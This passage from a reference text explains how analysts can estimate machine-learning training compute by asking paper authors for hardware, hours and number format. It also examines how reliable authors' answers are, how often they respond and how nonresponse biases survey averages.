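Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia sent a short email with the subject line "Information Request: Computing Infrastructure Used in your Paper". They introduced themselves as researchers on the environmental impact of machine learning and named the paper. They then asked for the training location (the location of a local cluster, or the cloud provider and server region), the hardware used, and "the total training time of your models".

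These questions suited an estimate of carbon emissions. The location gave the carbon intensity of the local electricity, and the hardware gave the chip's maximum rated power. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia did not need the number format because their calculation used this rated power whatever arithmetic the chip was doing. A FLOP estimate needs the number format but not the location.

The question about time is ambiguous. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia needed the total for all the chips, but an author could reasonably give the elapsed time. The email did not explicitly ask for the number of chips, so an analyst could not always convert one into the other. If an author replied "V100s, 24 hours" about a run on 16 chips, the analyst might record 24 GPU-hours, which is too low by a factor of 16. "Your models" is also unclear when a paper describes several, because the author could give the time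 for the largest one or the total for all of them.

In the compute section of an online form, Hao and colleagues asked whether the work had used GPUs, CPUs (general-purpose processors) or no computing resources. They then asked for the number of GPUs, their type, the memory of each one and the "Average Single GPU running time" in hours. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the average hours gives GPU-hours, which removes the ambiguity in the email.

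The form was less clear about what the hours covered. Hao and colleagues asked for the "Number of GPUs that I used in this paper", which could include GPUs that only tested a finished model. Respondents said they had often run experiments on several clusters, but the form had only one field for the number of GPUs. It also had no option for TPUs. Memory size can help identify the exact version of a chip, but it is a poor guide to its speed. The A100, for example, has the same peak speed with 40 or 80 gigabytes. The only compulsory question in this section was the first, about the type of resource, so a respondent could submit the form without giving any numbers.

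| Information needed for a FLOP estimate | Email (Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia) | Form (Hao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Yes | Yes |
| Number of chips | Not explicitly | Yes |
| Training time | Yes, but could mean elapsed time or GPU-hours | Average hours per GPU |
| Number format | No | No |
| Utilization | No | No |
| Final run separated from other work | No | No |

### Converting one reply

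Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia explain hardware hours with the example of 16 GPUs running for 24 hours, or 384 GPU-hours. Suppose an author gives this answer and says the GPUs were V100s, the most common chip in Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia's survey. The run used 384 × 3,600 = 1.38 million chip-seconds. To get FLOP, the analyst multiplies this by the chip's peak speed and a utilization of, say, 0.3.

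The V100's peak speed depends on the number format and on whether the run used tensor cores, the chip's specialized units for multiplying matrices.

| Arithmetic | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Training compute at 0.3 utilization |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 15.7 | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| FP16 without tensor cores | 31.4 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| FP16 with tensor cores | 125 | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

One more question therefore removes a factor-of-eight uncertainty. It has to cover both the number format and whether the team used tensor cores, since an answer of "FP16" alone would leave a factor of four. The question matters even more for the A100, whose peak speed is 16 times higher in 16-bit formats with tensor cores than in ordinary FP32.

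Some authors will not know which number format they used, and the analyst may have to rely on the software's default settings. PyTorch, a popular training library, has a mixed-precision mode that does much of the arithmetic in 16 bits, but users have to switch it on in their own code. Sevilla and colleagues incorrectly state that PyTorch has chosen FP16 automatically on suitable hardware since mid-2020. Asking an author to check whether mixed-precision mode was on, or to share the training script, is safer than inferring the format from the date.

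The factor of eight assumes that utilization is the same in both formats, which may not be true. *How to Measure FLOP/s for Neural Networks Empirically?* (Hobbhahn, 2021) reports a utilization between 0.3 and 0.75 for most of the 13 image-classification networks trained on a single P100. GPT-3 achieved only 0.2 on V100s. With a utilization of 0.75 in FP32 and 0.2 with tensor cores, the two estimates for the example run would be 1.6 × 10¹⁹ and 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, only about a factor of two apart.

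With a measured training speed, an analyst can calculate training compute without knowing the number format or utilization. Many training programs log how many tokens or images they process per second. Multiplying this speed by the FLOP needed for each token or image and by the elapsed time in seconds gives the training compute. The analyst still needs to know the model's design and whether the logged speed is for one chip or the whole cluster.

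### A FLOP total or its ingredients

An analyst could skip this conversion by asking for the total number of FLOP. *Please Report Your Compute*, by Sevilla and colleagues, urges researchers to publish that total and says, "Just reporting training time and hardware is not an acceptable substitute." The V100 example supports this, since the same chip and training time can give estimates eight times apart. A total in FLOP also allows direct comparisons between runs on different chips.

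Their advice is for researchers writing papers, who have time to calculate carefully. Someone answering an email may not have a total ready. Sevilla and colleagues found no explicit FLOP count or similarly unambiguous figure in any of the papers that won awards or honorable mentions at three major AI conferences in 2021. An author without a total would have to estimate it, perhaps from an assumed chip speed, as "Attention Is All You Need" does.

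Authors who try to measure their total may use a profiler, a tool that records what a program does as it runs. Hobbhahn found that several tools counted the forward pass correctly but could not count the backward pass. An NVIDIA tool meant to count both recorded zero FLOP for some operations and counted one operation 16 times. After Hobbhahn removed the duplicates, two networks still had an implausibly low utilization of around 0.04, which he attributed to further miscounting.

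These tests date from 2021, and better tools now exist. *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano* (2026) uses a PyTorch counter that calculates operations from matrix sizes, and treats its results as the true values. Older problems persist in some cases. The documentation for *Flops Profiler*, part of the DeepSpeed library for training large models, describes measuring the forward pass. In *On Counting FLOPs/Energy for the Model*, a PyTorch forum user reports that three standard tools gave different results for a network built from unusual operations.

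Authors may also count operations differently. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, twofold differences between papers most often arise because some authors count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation instead of two. The abbreviation can also confuse readers, because "FLOPS" can mean operations per second while "FLOPs" means a number of operations. An analyst who asks for a total should therefore write out "total number of operations, not operations per second".

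Asking for chips, hours and number format works better than asking for a FLOP total, because authors are more likely to know them and the analyst can convert every reply in the same way. The analyst can still include an optional question about the FLOP total to check the result. If the author's total is half the analyst's, the author may have counted each multiplication and addition together as one operation. If it is a third, the author may have left out the backward pass, and if it is a sixth, the author may have done both. Uncertainty about utilization can produce similar gaps, so the analyst should ask how the author got the total before correcting it.

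### Recording the answer

The analyst should keep the author's exact words separate from the converted figure, so that the estimate can be recalculated if the analyst later finds a better value for utilization. The record should also include the date, the person's role in the project, and whether the answer came from logs or memory. Each figure that came from an author should be labeled as such, so that others can compare authors' answers with outside estimates. The 2022 dataset of Sevilla, Heim and colleagues lacked this label.

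The same record should include the uncertainty. If the researcher in the V100 example confirms FP16 with tensor cores, a utilization between 0.2 and 0.5 gives a range of 3.5 to 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is well within the factor of three that Epoch AI's "Confident" label allows. The standard for developers' own estimates can be much stricter. The European Commission's guidelines accept any estimation method with an overall error of no more than 30%, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). An assumed utilization is unlikely to be that accurate, but a developer with complete training logs could meet the standard.

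If the analyst sends the converted figure back to the author with a sentence describing the run, the author can correct any misunderstandings. For the Evolved Transformer, that sentence might have been "You trained 15,000 full-size candidate models". The analyst should also ask for permission to publish. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia did not mention publication in their email, although they later put the data for their analysis in a public repository.

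### A model questionnaire

The following questionnaire is this reference's own synthesis, and nobody has yet tested it on authors. The first four questions are enough for a basic estimate, so a busy author can stop there.

1. Which chips did you use for the final training run of [model name], and how many? Please count whole chips, not cores, and list each set-up if you used more than one.
2. How long did the run take? Please say whether this is elapsed time or total GPU-hours.
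3. Which number format did you use (for example FP32, FP16, BF16 or FP8), and did you switch on mixed precision? If you are unsure, which software and version did you use?
4. Did you start from an existing model? If so, which one?
5. How many parameters does the model use for each token or example, and how many tokens or examples did you train on, counting repeats?
6. Did you measure utilization or training speed? If so, what was it, and did the measurement cover the whole run?
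7. If you used reinforcement learning, how many GPU-hours did it take, and how many tokens did the model generate? Did another model score the results, and how large was it?
8. If you used synthetic data, which model generated it, and how many tokens?
9. Roughly how much compute went into trials, failed runs and tuning, compared with the final run?
10. If you know the total number of operations (not operations per second), what is it, and how did you calculate it? Did you count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation or two?
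11. Do these answers come from logs or from memory? May we publish them, and may we name you as the source?

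## How authors' answers compare with their papers

The 2025 survey by Hao and colleagues allows a direct comparison between authors' answers about their GPUs and the information in their papers. It was part of a wider study of how computing resources relate to publication and citations. According to the study's website, *Chasing Compute* by Hao, Huang and colleagues, respondents supplied details that their papers did not document. Some papers did give a figure that could be compared with the author's answer, and the two did not always match.

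### The survey and its sample

Between September and December 2024, 229 first authors answered questions about 312 papers on foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Hao and colleagues excluded another 56 responses. Some came from people who were not first authors, or repeated a co-author's answers about the same paper. Others concerned unfinished or unrelated work, left required questions blank or gave illogical answers. Removing illogical answers is sensible, but it makes authors look somewhat more reliable than the full set of responses would.

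Because recruitment was open, the sample has no response rate to compare with the 15.4% that Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia reported. Volunteers may keep better records than other authors or be more willing to share them, so the results may not hold for authors in general.

Hao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o language model to collect details from papers. They ran the extraction ten times and took a majority vote. This removes random errors, but not a misreading that the model makes every time.

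### What the answers added

Authors gave the number of GPUs for 288 of the 312 papers, the GPU type for 292 and the running time for 281, at least 90% in each case. The preprint is inconsistent about how many papers already stated these details, so it is unclear how much of this information was new.

According to the preprint, readers found the number of GPUs in 172 PDFs, the type in 141 and the hours in 249. It also reports that these items were missing from 59.7%, 48.3% and 88.6% of papers, respectively. The preprint therefore uses the same numbers both for papers that had the information and for papers that lacked it, since 172 is 59.7% of 288, 141 is 48.3% of 292, and 249 is 88.6% of 281.

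| Item | Papers with an author's answer | Number in the preprint | Share stating the item, if the number counts papers that had it | Share stating the item, if the number counts papers that lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 288 | 172 | 59.7% | 40.3% |
| GPU type | 292 | 141 | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| Running time | 281 | 249 | 88.6% | 11.4% |

The website repeats the totals of 229 authors and 312 papers, but gives neither these counts nor a correction.

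Evidence from other papers strongly favors the last column. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. They found an identifiable GPU model in 49.6% of the papers and both a model and a count in 38.5%, close to the 51.7% and 40.3% in the last column. They also checked 240 papers that reported GPU use for any sign of how much computing the work used, such as its duration, number of runs or token count. Only 92 (38.3%) had one, so it is hard to believe that 88.6% of the papers in the survey stated their running time.

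If the numbers count papers that lacked the item, authors supplied 172 missing GPU counts, 141 missing GPU types and 249 missing running times. The running times matter most for estimating compute, since they would be available for 281 papers instead of 32. If the numbers instead count papers that reported the item, the survey would have added only 32 running times.

Hao and colleagues compared GPU counts for 140 papers that had a figure from both sources, but under the likelier reading only 116 did. The comparison may have used a different set of extracted figures, and GPT-4o may have returned a number for some papers in which readers found none. The count of 140 also remains uncertain until Hao and colleagues publish a correction or the underlying records.

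### How often the two counts matched

Authors reported more GPUs than their papers did in 65 of the 140 cases (46.4%), fewer in 21 (15.0%), and the same number in 54 (38.6%). These percentages don't show the size of the differences. If a paper listed 8 GPUs, answers of 9 and 800 would both count as mismatches.

A match between an author's answer and the paper does not prove that the figure is right. Authors were asked on the form for a link to the paper, so some may have had it open and copied the number, which would make the paper and the answer one source.

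Where authors' answers differ from their papers, about three are higher for every one that is lower. If errors were equally likely in either direction, a split this lopsided toward higher answers would occur less than once in 100,000 times. That calculation treats the papers as independent, which is not quite true because some authors answered for more than one. Still, random lapses of memory are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

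### Why authors might report more GPUs

Authors' answers may differ from their papers because papers leave out some experiments or because researchers work with several cluster configurations. Both explanations appear in the study and are plausible, but they have different implications for whether the paper is wrong.

Unreported work is common. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), a study of methods for describing language models' internal activity in words, lists GPU-hours for each experiment assuming that everything worked the first time. Its authors call this a generous lower bound and say they most likely used far more. Unreported experiments add GPU-hours, but they raise the GPU count only if they ran on additional machines. Repeating a failed experiment on the same eight GPUs, for example, doubles the GPU-hours but still uses eight GPUs.

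Tuning is one way that could happen. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* (2021) reports interviews with 11 especially active users of a cluster at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organization. Seven said that more than half their jobs were repetitive training runs on a single GPU, for purposes that included tuning. A researcher who runs 16 such jobs at once could truthfully write in a paper that each model was trained on one GPU and report 16 GPUs on a survey form.

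Papers with several hardware configurations create a similar problem even when they report everything. Chen and colleagues give the example of a paper that used four V100s for one model and 16 for another. They would record 16, because their rule is to take the largest configuration, but someone else might add the two and answer 20, or describe only the smaller model and answer 4. The survey form and the instructions to GPT-4o both asked for a single "Number of GPU(s) used", so an author and GPT-4o could have chosen different numbers from the same correct description. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that papers using different GPUs for different tasks were hard to categorize.

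Some of the mismatches must also come from misreading. When two researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues independently read 120 papers, they recorded the same GPU count for 87.5%. In a larger test, about 86% of the GPU records that GPT-4o mini extracted had the right GPU model and count. A similar error rate would affect about 19 of the 140 papers in the survey, far fewer than the 86 that didn't match. The number of misread papers could be higher, since Chen and colleagues let GPT-4o mini list several configurations and Hao and colleagues asked for only one.

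Misreading by the program could also explain some of the 21 lower answers, which unreported experiments cannot explain. Papers often mention the hardware used for earlier models. If the program counted another team's 1,024 chips as the authors' own, a correct answer would look much too low. To reduce this risk, Chen and colleagues removed introductions and related-work sections before extracting anything.

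| Possible cause | Author's count, compared with the paper's | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper omits experiments on other machines | Higher | Job logs for the whole project |
| The paper describes one run and the author describes the project | Higher | Asking the author what the number covers |
| The paper lists several configurations | Higher or lower | Rereading the paper |
| The extraction picked up another team's hardware | Usually lower, if the other team's model was larger | Rereading the paper |
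| The author misremembers | Higher or lower | The training script or job log |

The paper's number and the author's number often cover different things, which probably explains a large share of the mismatches. This explanation fits both the direction of the mismatches and the design of the form, but the published percentages aren't enough to work out how large that share is. An analyst should therefore find out what each number covers before replacing a paper's count with an author's higher one.

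### How well people remember

No published study seems to check AI researchers' recollections of their GPU use against cluster logs. The study of the Vector Institute's cluster had both logs and interviews, but used the interviews to describe the workload rather than to test anyone's memory.

*Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (2025) reports a survey of supercomputer users in which 73% said they knew how many node-hours their jobs used (a node is one computer in a cluster, and may contain several GPUs). About a quarter did not, even for computing they were still using. The survey measured whether people thought they knew, so some of the 73% may not have been able to give the right number.

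Research on phone use offers a more direct test, because phones log what their owners do. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared an app's records with the answers of 495 adolescents. The app recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. The adolescents reported an average of 1.63 hours when they answered soon after the tracking period. When they described the past year, they reported 1.44 hours, about 12% less than the app recorded.

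An average can be accurate even when individual reports contain large errors. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of people's screen-time reports came within 5% of the logged time. Errors that cancel out have little effect on an average over many models, but they still make single database entries unreliable.

People can also err in a consistent direction that depends on the length of the task. A blog post, *a surprising retrospective task estimation dataset* (2024), discusses data in which people estimated how long tasks had taken them. The fitted relationship, apparently in minutes, was:

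estimated time = 2 × (actual time)^0.73

On average, people estimated 13-minute tasks about right, overestimated shorter ones, and underestimated longer ones. A 60-minute task would get an estimate of about 40 minutes. People also favored round numbers. Twenty minutes made up 18% of the estimates but only 8.5% of the actual times.

None of this applies directly to GPU use. People use their phones in many short, unplanned sessions, whereas a researcher usually chooses the type and number of GPUs before starting a job. The type and number should be easier to remember than the running time, especially when a project involved dozens of runs. Anyone who answered Hao and colleagues in late 2024 about a 2022 paper was also recalling work that was nearly two years old or older.

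A researcher's imperfect memory may still be much more accurate than an outsider's guess. Patterson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that when papers omitted their carbon emissions, estimates of those emissions had been wrong by factors of 100 to 100,000. Emissions depend on more than compute, but these errors are far larger than the gaps in the phone studies. With automatic records, researchers would rely much less on memory. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues described an internal Google tool, then in development, that would record information about training.

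### Correct numbers that mean different things

An author's answer can mislead an analyst even if the author consults perfect records. A GPU count, for example, doesn't include time. The 384 GPU-hours in the example from Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia could come from 16 GPUs running for 24 hours or 8 running for 48. Suppose a paper reports the second arrangement and the author remembers the first. An analyst who multiplies the author's 16 GPUs by the paper's 48 hours gets 768 GPU-hours, twice the correct figure, although each source is right on its own. Compute was therefore not necessarily underestimated for all of the 46.4% of papers with higher answers.

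Running times are ambiguous when jobs overlap. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports ten training runs that ran at the same time on a shared GPU. Their durations add up to 105.33 hours, but the whole batch took 11.19 hours. If one GPU did all the work, as the paper assumes for its estimate, the batch used about 11 GPU-hours. An author who added up the durations in the logs would report more than nine times as much.

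Even true GPU-hours measure how long researchers held the chips, including any time the chips sat idle. In *ComputeWise* (2026), a study of how AI research agents waste computing time, the fastest run of one task held four GPUs for 1.74 hours (6.9 GPU-hours), and the slowest held them for 3.68 hours (14.7 GPU-hours) to do the same training work. The slowest run left all four GPUs idle for two hours between batches of training, which accounts for roughly the whole difference. The study selected tasks on which agents wasted GPU time, so a factor of two is not typical. Still, an analyst who applied the usual utilization to both totals would get two different compute figures for the same work.

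Some research teams report the compute for a whole study separately from the compute for individual models. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which covers models trained on brain scans, lists about 10,347 GPU-hours for all its experiments and states that this figure is distinct from the FLOP estimates it uses to compare models. Work on the largest set of scans accounts for 46% of those hours. Because the survey form is loosely worded, an author might answer with the total for the whole study. An analyst who then assigned all those hours to the largest model would overestimate its compute at least twofold.

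Utilization is the easiest term to misunderstand, because it means something else in nvidia-smi, a common NVIDIA monitoring tool that can show 100% when only a small part of the chip is working. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a university cluster, describes a job that registers as 100% while using one of the 108 processing units on an A100. An author may copy that number accurately from a log, but it doesn't measure the share of peak speed the run achieved. If the true share was 40%, entering 100% in the hardware method would make the compute estimate 2.5 times the true value.

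### Asking about a discrepancy

Medical researchers have more experience of asking authors about their published methods. In *Quality of randomized controlled trials of new generation antidepressants and antipsychotics*, a team interviewed authors from 58 trials in a Chinese research database, asking among other things how they had assigned patients to treatments. The published reports had suggested that 16 of the trials used a sound random method, but after the interviews the team still considered only seven of these sound. Of 32 trials whose reports had been unclear, 20 had used an unsuitable method, such as alternating between treatments in order of arrival.

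Those answers are fairly convincing because the authors were admitting to weaknesses in their own work. Authors who report a higher GPU count aren't admitting to a weakness, and that alone is a reason to trust the figure less. The interviews also covered how the researchers had carried out each step, which can't be learned from a single number on a form.

Authors can sometimes explain a specific discrepancy when someone points it out. *Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Tinnitus Trials* emailed authors about 62 publications that differed from the trials' registered plans. Fourteen replied. Eight gave reasons such as inattention, inexperience with registration and a trial that had not gone as planned, four gave no reason, and two denied there was a discrepancy. An analyst could do the same with GPU counts by quoting the paper's figure beside the author's and asking which experiments each covers.

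## Who replies and who does not

Most authors do not supply compute details for their papers when asked. For *Counting Carbon*, Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia emailed first authors about 500 papers and sent several reminders. They obtained usable information about 77 of the papers, a response rate of 15.4%.

### The 77 papers in *Counting Carbon*

Some teams had trained more than one model, so the 77 papers yielded data on 95 models. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia did not report how many of the other 423 authors refused, replied without the details or never answered. They describe the 15% as authors who were "willing to share relevant information", but any author whose email address had expired would not have received the request.

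Some of the 423 may have had nothing to share. Splitting the sample equally would give 100 papers for each of the five tasks, but the 2020 version of Thompson and colleagues' dataset had only 40 models for finding names in text and 60 for question answering. Either the dataset had grown by the time of the survey, or some of the sampled papers did not introduce a model.

Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia give the number of models for each task, but for papers they give only the total, 77. The four tasks other than image classification have 60 models between them, so at least 17 of the papers must concern image classification. At most 9 concern object detection. Image classification researchers were therefore at least 1.9 times as likely to supply data as object detection researchers.

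| Task | Models | Publication years | Papers with data, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 35 | 2012–2021 | 17 to 35 |
| Machine translation | 30 | 2016–2021 | 12 to 30 |
| Finding names in text | 11 | 2015–2021 | 11 at most |
| Question answering | 10 | 2016–2021 | 10 at most |
| Object detection | 9 | 2019–2021 | 9 at most |

Every model from before 2015 is an image classifier, so a trend fitted to this sample would begin with a single task.

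Developers trained 48 of the 95 models in the United States and 18 in China. The other 29 came from nine other countries, none in Africa or South America. The most common chip was the V100. Thirty models used it, each trained on between 1 and 128 chips. Nine models used Google's TPU v3, in one case 1,024 at once, and 12 used consumer graphics cards, either the RTX 2080 Ti or the GTX 1080.

Training times ranged from about 15 minutes of chip time to more than 400,000 hours, with a median of 72 hours. GPT-3 took over 3.5 million GPU-hours, nearly 50,000 times the median. The survey therefore covers ordinary research models much better than the largest ones.

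A few large models also dominate the survey's totals. All 95 together emitted about 253 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. The model with the longest training time accounts for roughly 30 tons or more, over a tenth of the total, so one author's decision to reply noticeably changed the result. (Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia also give average emissions of 487 tons for models from 2015–2016 and 2,020 tons for 2020–2022. These averages are impossible with a total of 253 tons, and the unit was probably kilograms.)

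Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia acknowledge that the sample is "not fully representative of the field as a whole", which they attribute to the variety of models and how quickly the field changes. They do not compare the papers that yielded data with the rest. The publication year and the authors' institutions are public for all 500 papers, and the model's size often is too, so an analyst could still make that comparison.

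### CSET's survey of researchers

In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University asked AI researchers about their own projects rather than about named papers. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues used the answers in *Resource Democratization* (2024) to study whether a lack of compute was holding back AI research in the United States.

The survey team collected email addresses for 27,172 US-affiliated authors who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Gelles and Kinoshita explained in an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), that this list contained too few industry researchers, who publish less in such venues. The team therefore randomly picked about 5,000 LinkedIn profiles of people in technical AI jobs and found email addresses for 3,894 of them.

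The survey drew 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Gelles and colleagues do not state a response rate, but if everyone on both lists received an invitation, the rate was about 1.7%. Rates this low are common in surveys of technology workers. CSET got 1.4% from AI professionals at US companies in another survey, and the research organization RAND got 1.1% from software engineers.

Large surveys of AI researchers can get higher response rates. AI Impacts, which runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, wrote to about 20,000 authors in 2023 and heard from 15% of them. In the *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts compares this with 4% for a similar survey by another group. It also cites an analysis of 199 surveys on various subjects, in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys with longer invitation lists tended to have lower rates.

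CSET's respondents chose a range for the GPU-hours used by their most compute-intensive project of the previous five years. More of them could give GPU-hours (332) than the cost (261), which supports asking for hardware time. But the answers cannot fill gaps in a database of models, because respondents did not name a model and two colleagues could have described the same project. The answers also provide little evidence about typical projects, since respondents described their largest ones.

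About two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia and 29% in industry. Gelles and colleagues found no meaningful difference in GPU-hours between the two groups, and suggest that academics may have used cheaper, slower GPUs. Nonresponse could also have hidden a difference. Among industry researchers, 18% reported neither GPU-hours nor cost, compared with 9% of academics, and people working on the largest commercial models may have ignored the invitation.

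CSET gathered another 47 responses by circulating the survey through networks, and including them did not change the core results. This is a weak test for nonresponse bias, since those 47 people had also chosen to take part.

### Requests for data and explanations

Researchers in medicine and biology have often tested whether authors will share their data. The response rates do not apply directly to requests for compute figures, because sending a dataset takes more work than naming a chip. However, these studies separate the stages at which a request can fail.

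Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, examined articles published in 333 open-access journals in January 2019. In 1,792 of them, the authors had said they would share their data. When Gabelica and colleagues asked for it, 254 authors (14%) replied and 122 (6.8%) supplied it, so counting every reply as a success would have roughly doubled the apparent success rate.

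For *The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age* (2013), Vines, Albert and colleagues requested measurements of plants and animals from 516 papers that were 2 to 22 years old. They received 101 datasets, just under 20%. Among authors who reported what had become of their data, the odds that it still existed fell by 17% for each additional year of the paper's age. The odds are the probability that the data still existed divided by the probability that it did not. If 90% of datasets survived at first, this decline would leave about 78% after five years and 58% after ten.

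Requests for explanations of machine learning papers have had more success. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code. Raff emailed the authors about 50 of them and got a reply about 26 (52%). He reproduced 22 of those 26, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not reply.

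This contrast does not prove that the replies caused the successes. Raff notes that a reply may have increased his motivation, and authors who answer email may also write clearer papers. He often emailed authors because a step or setting was missing or unclear, so the 50 papers were probably harder to reproduce than average. Of the 205 papers whose authors he did not email, he reproduced 139, or 68%. Papers by authors who do not reply may therefore be unusually hard to interpret, and an analyst who infers compute from them may make larger errors.

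| Study | Request | Contacted | Any reply | Usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia | Training location, hardware and time | 500 papers | Not published | 15.4% |
| Gelles and colleagues | Survey of 30 to 35 multiple-choice questions | Up to 31,066 people | Not published | About 1.7%, including partial responses |
| AI Impacts (2023) | Survey on the future of AI | About 20,000 people | Not published | 15% |
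| Raff | Questions about a method | 50 papers | 52% | Not published |
| Vines and colleagues | A dataset | 516 papers | 37% | 20% |
| Gabelica and colleagues | A dataset the authors had offered to share | 1,792 papers | 14% | 6.8% |

The two highest reply rates come from studies that tried more than one author per paper, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the higher rates to this alone. Raff, for instance, wrote about particular difficulties with each paper and counted any reply, whether or not it answered his question.

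### Why authors stay silent

The breakdown by Vines and colleagues shows how much of a low response rate has nothing to do with refusal.

| Outcome | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No working email address | 131 | 25% |
| No response | 194 | 38% |
| Reply did not give the status of the data | 33 | 6% |
| Data lost or on obsolete storage | 37 | 7% |
| Data exists but authors would not share it | 20 | 4% |
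| Data received | 101 | 20% |

Email addresses failed more often for older papers. Among papers from 2003 to 2011, which were about as old as most of those in the Luccioni survey, 18% had no working address. If the same share of Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia's emails never arrived, about 19% of the authors who received one supplied data. The share of their emails that failed may be higher, because they wrote only to the first author, while Vines and colleagues looked for the addresses of up to three authors per paper. First authors are often students, who may lose their university address when they graduate.

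Some authors reply but no longer have the information. Vines and colleagues heard from authors whose data was on a stolen computer, on floppy disks they could no longer read, or possibly in a parent's attic. Among authors who reported the status of their data, all those with papers from 2011 still had it, compared with a third of those with papers from 1991. Cluster logs may disappear faster than data an author deliberately kept, though the author may still remember the type of chip.

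Lack of time is harder to measure, because the busiest people are also the least likely to say why they didn't share. In *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, a team requested data from 119 trials that had no data sharing statement and got replies about 19. Of the 11 who declined, five lacked ethics approval to share, three did not understand the project, two were already sharing with another team, and only one cited a lack of time. Four more agreed but never sent anything, possibly also for lack of time.

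AI Impacts points out that "don't have time" can conceal a bias, since the same person might have found time for a subject they cared about more. Questions about compute can also take longer to answer for larger projects. Someone who ran one job on four GPUs can answer in a minute, but a team with a large project may have to add up hundreds of runs on several clusters. Lack of time could therefore remove large projects from the sample more often than small ones.

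None of these studies measured embarrassment. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia told authors that they were studying carbon emissions, which may have discouraged those with the most energy-intensive models from replying. AI Impacts tries to prevent such self-selection by describing its subject only as "the future of AI progress". Raff did not identify the papers he failed to reproduce, to avoid any appearance of "naming and shaming". A promise not to identify papers might reassure authors whose records contradict what they published.

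### Companies that do not disclose

Researchers at a company may know the answer but not be allowed to share it. The clearest documented case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Two years earlier, Patterson's group had published the chip speed that OpenAI gave them for GPT-3.

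OpenAI planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. Those details might have included training compute, but an analyst who received the figure in confidence could not add it to a public database.

More than three years later, leading companies still drew complaints for not disclosing their training compute. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) argues that AI companies know how much compute they used for each model and could publish it immediately. Her piece summarizes an article she wrote with colleagues for Our World in Data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently said that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei, by then the chief executive of Anthropic, had written that "the public deserves to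 know what is going on". Ritchie considers training compute a simple place to start, since companies can easily postpone more general promises.

Her article is evidence that companies were not publishing the figures, which is weaker than evidence that they refused to share them, so someone at one of these companies might still answer a private question. The written statement on GPT-4 makes a reply less likely, and sending its authors more reminders would probably have achieved nothing.

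### How far silence can bias an average

Nonresponse does not make an individual author's answer less accurate. It causes trouble when an analyst uses the answers to describe all the models in the original sample. The error in the average is:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

The full sample's mean is a weighted average of the two groups' means, and subtracting it from the respondents' mean gives the formula above. For training compute, the means should be averages of base-10 logarithms, so that a few very large models don't dominate them. A difference of 1 is then one order of magnitude (OOM).

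If nonrespondents' compute in a survey like Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia's averages 0.5 OOM higher than respondents', or about three times as much, the respondents' mean is too low by 0.846 × 0.5, or about 0.42 OOM. That is a factor of about 2.6. The 0.5 OOM gap is illustrative, and the table shows how the result depends on it.

| Response rate | Nonrespondents 0.2 OOM higher | Nonrespondents 0.5 OOM higher | Nonrespondents 1 OOM higher |
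|---|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | 1.5 times too low | 2.6 times too low | 7.0 times too low |
| 30% | 1.4 times too low | 2.2 times too low | 5.0 times too low |
| 50% | 1.3 times too low | 1.8 times too low | 3.2 times too low |
| 80% | 1.1 times too low | 1.3 times too low | 1.6 times too low |

A few secretive companies alone would not produce a gap of 0.5 OOM. If 5% of the nonrespondents had trained models 1,000 times larger than the respondents' average, and the rest matched the respondents, the gap would be only 0.15 OOM. But that 5% may be the only part of the sample that matters for forecasting the largest models.

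The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Dead addresses and lost records mainly remove older papers, which tend to have used less compute, while confidentiality removes recent and large models. These effects partly cancel out in an overall average, but both would make compute appear to grow more slowly than it did.

Getting more replies reduces the bias only if the new respondents resemble the people who were missing. Suppose an analyst doubles the response rate from 15.4% to 30.8%, but all the new replies come from university groups with the same average compute as the first respondents. The respondents' mean does not change, and neither does its error. In the formula, the gap between respondents and nonrespondents widens from 0.5 to 0.61 OOM, which offsets the higher response rate.

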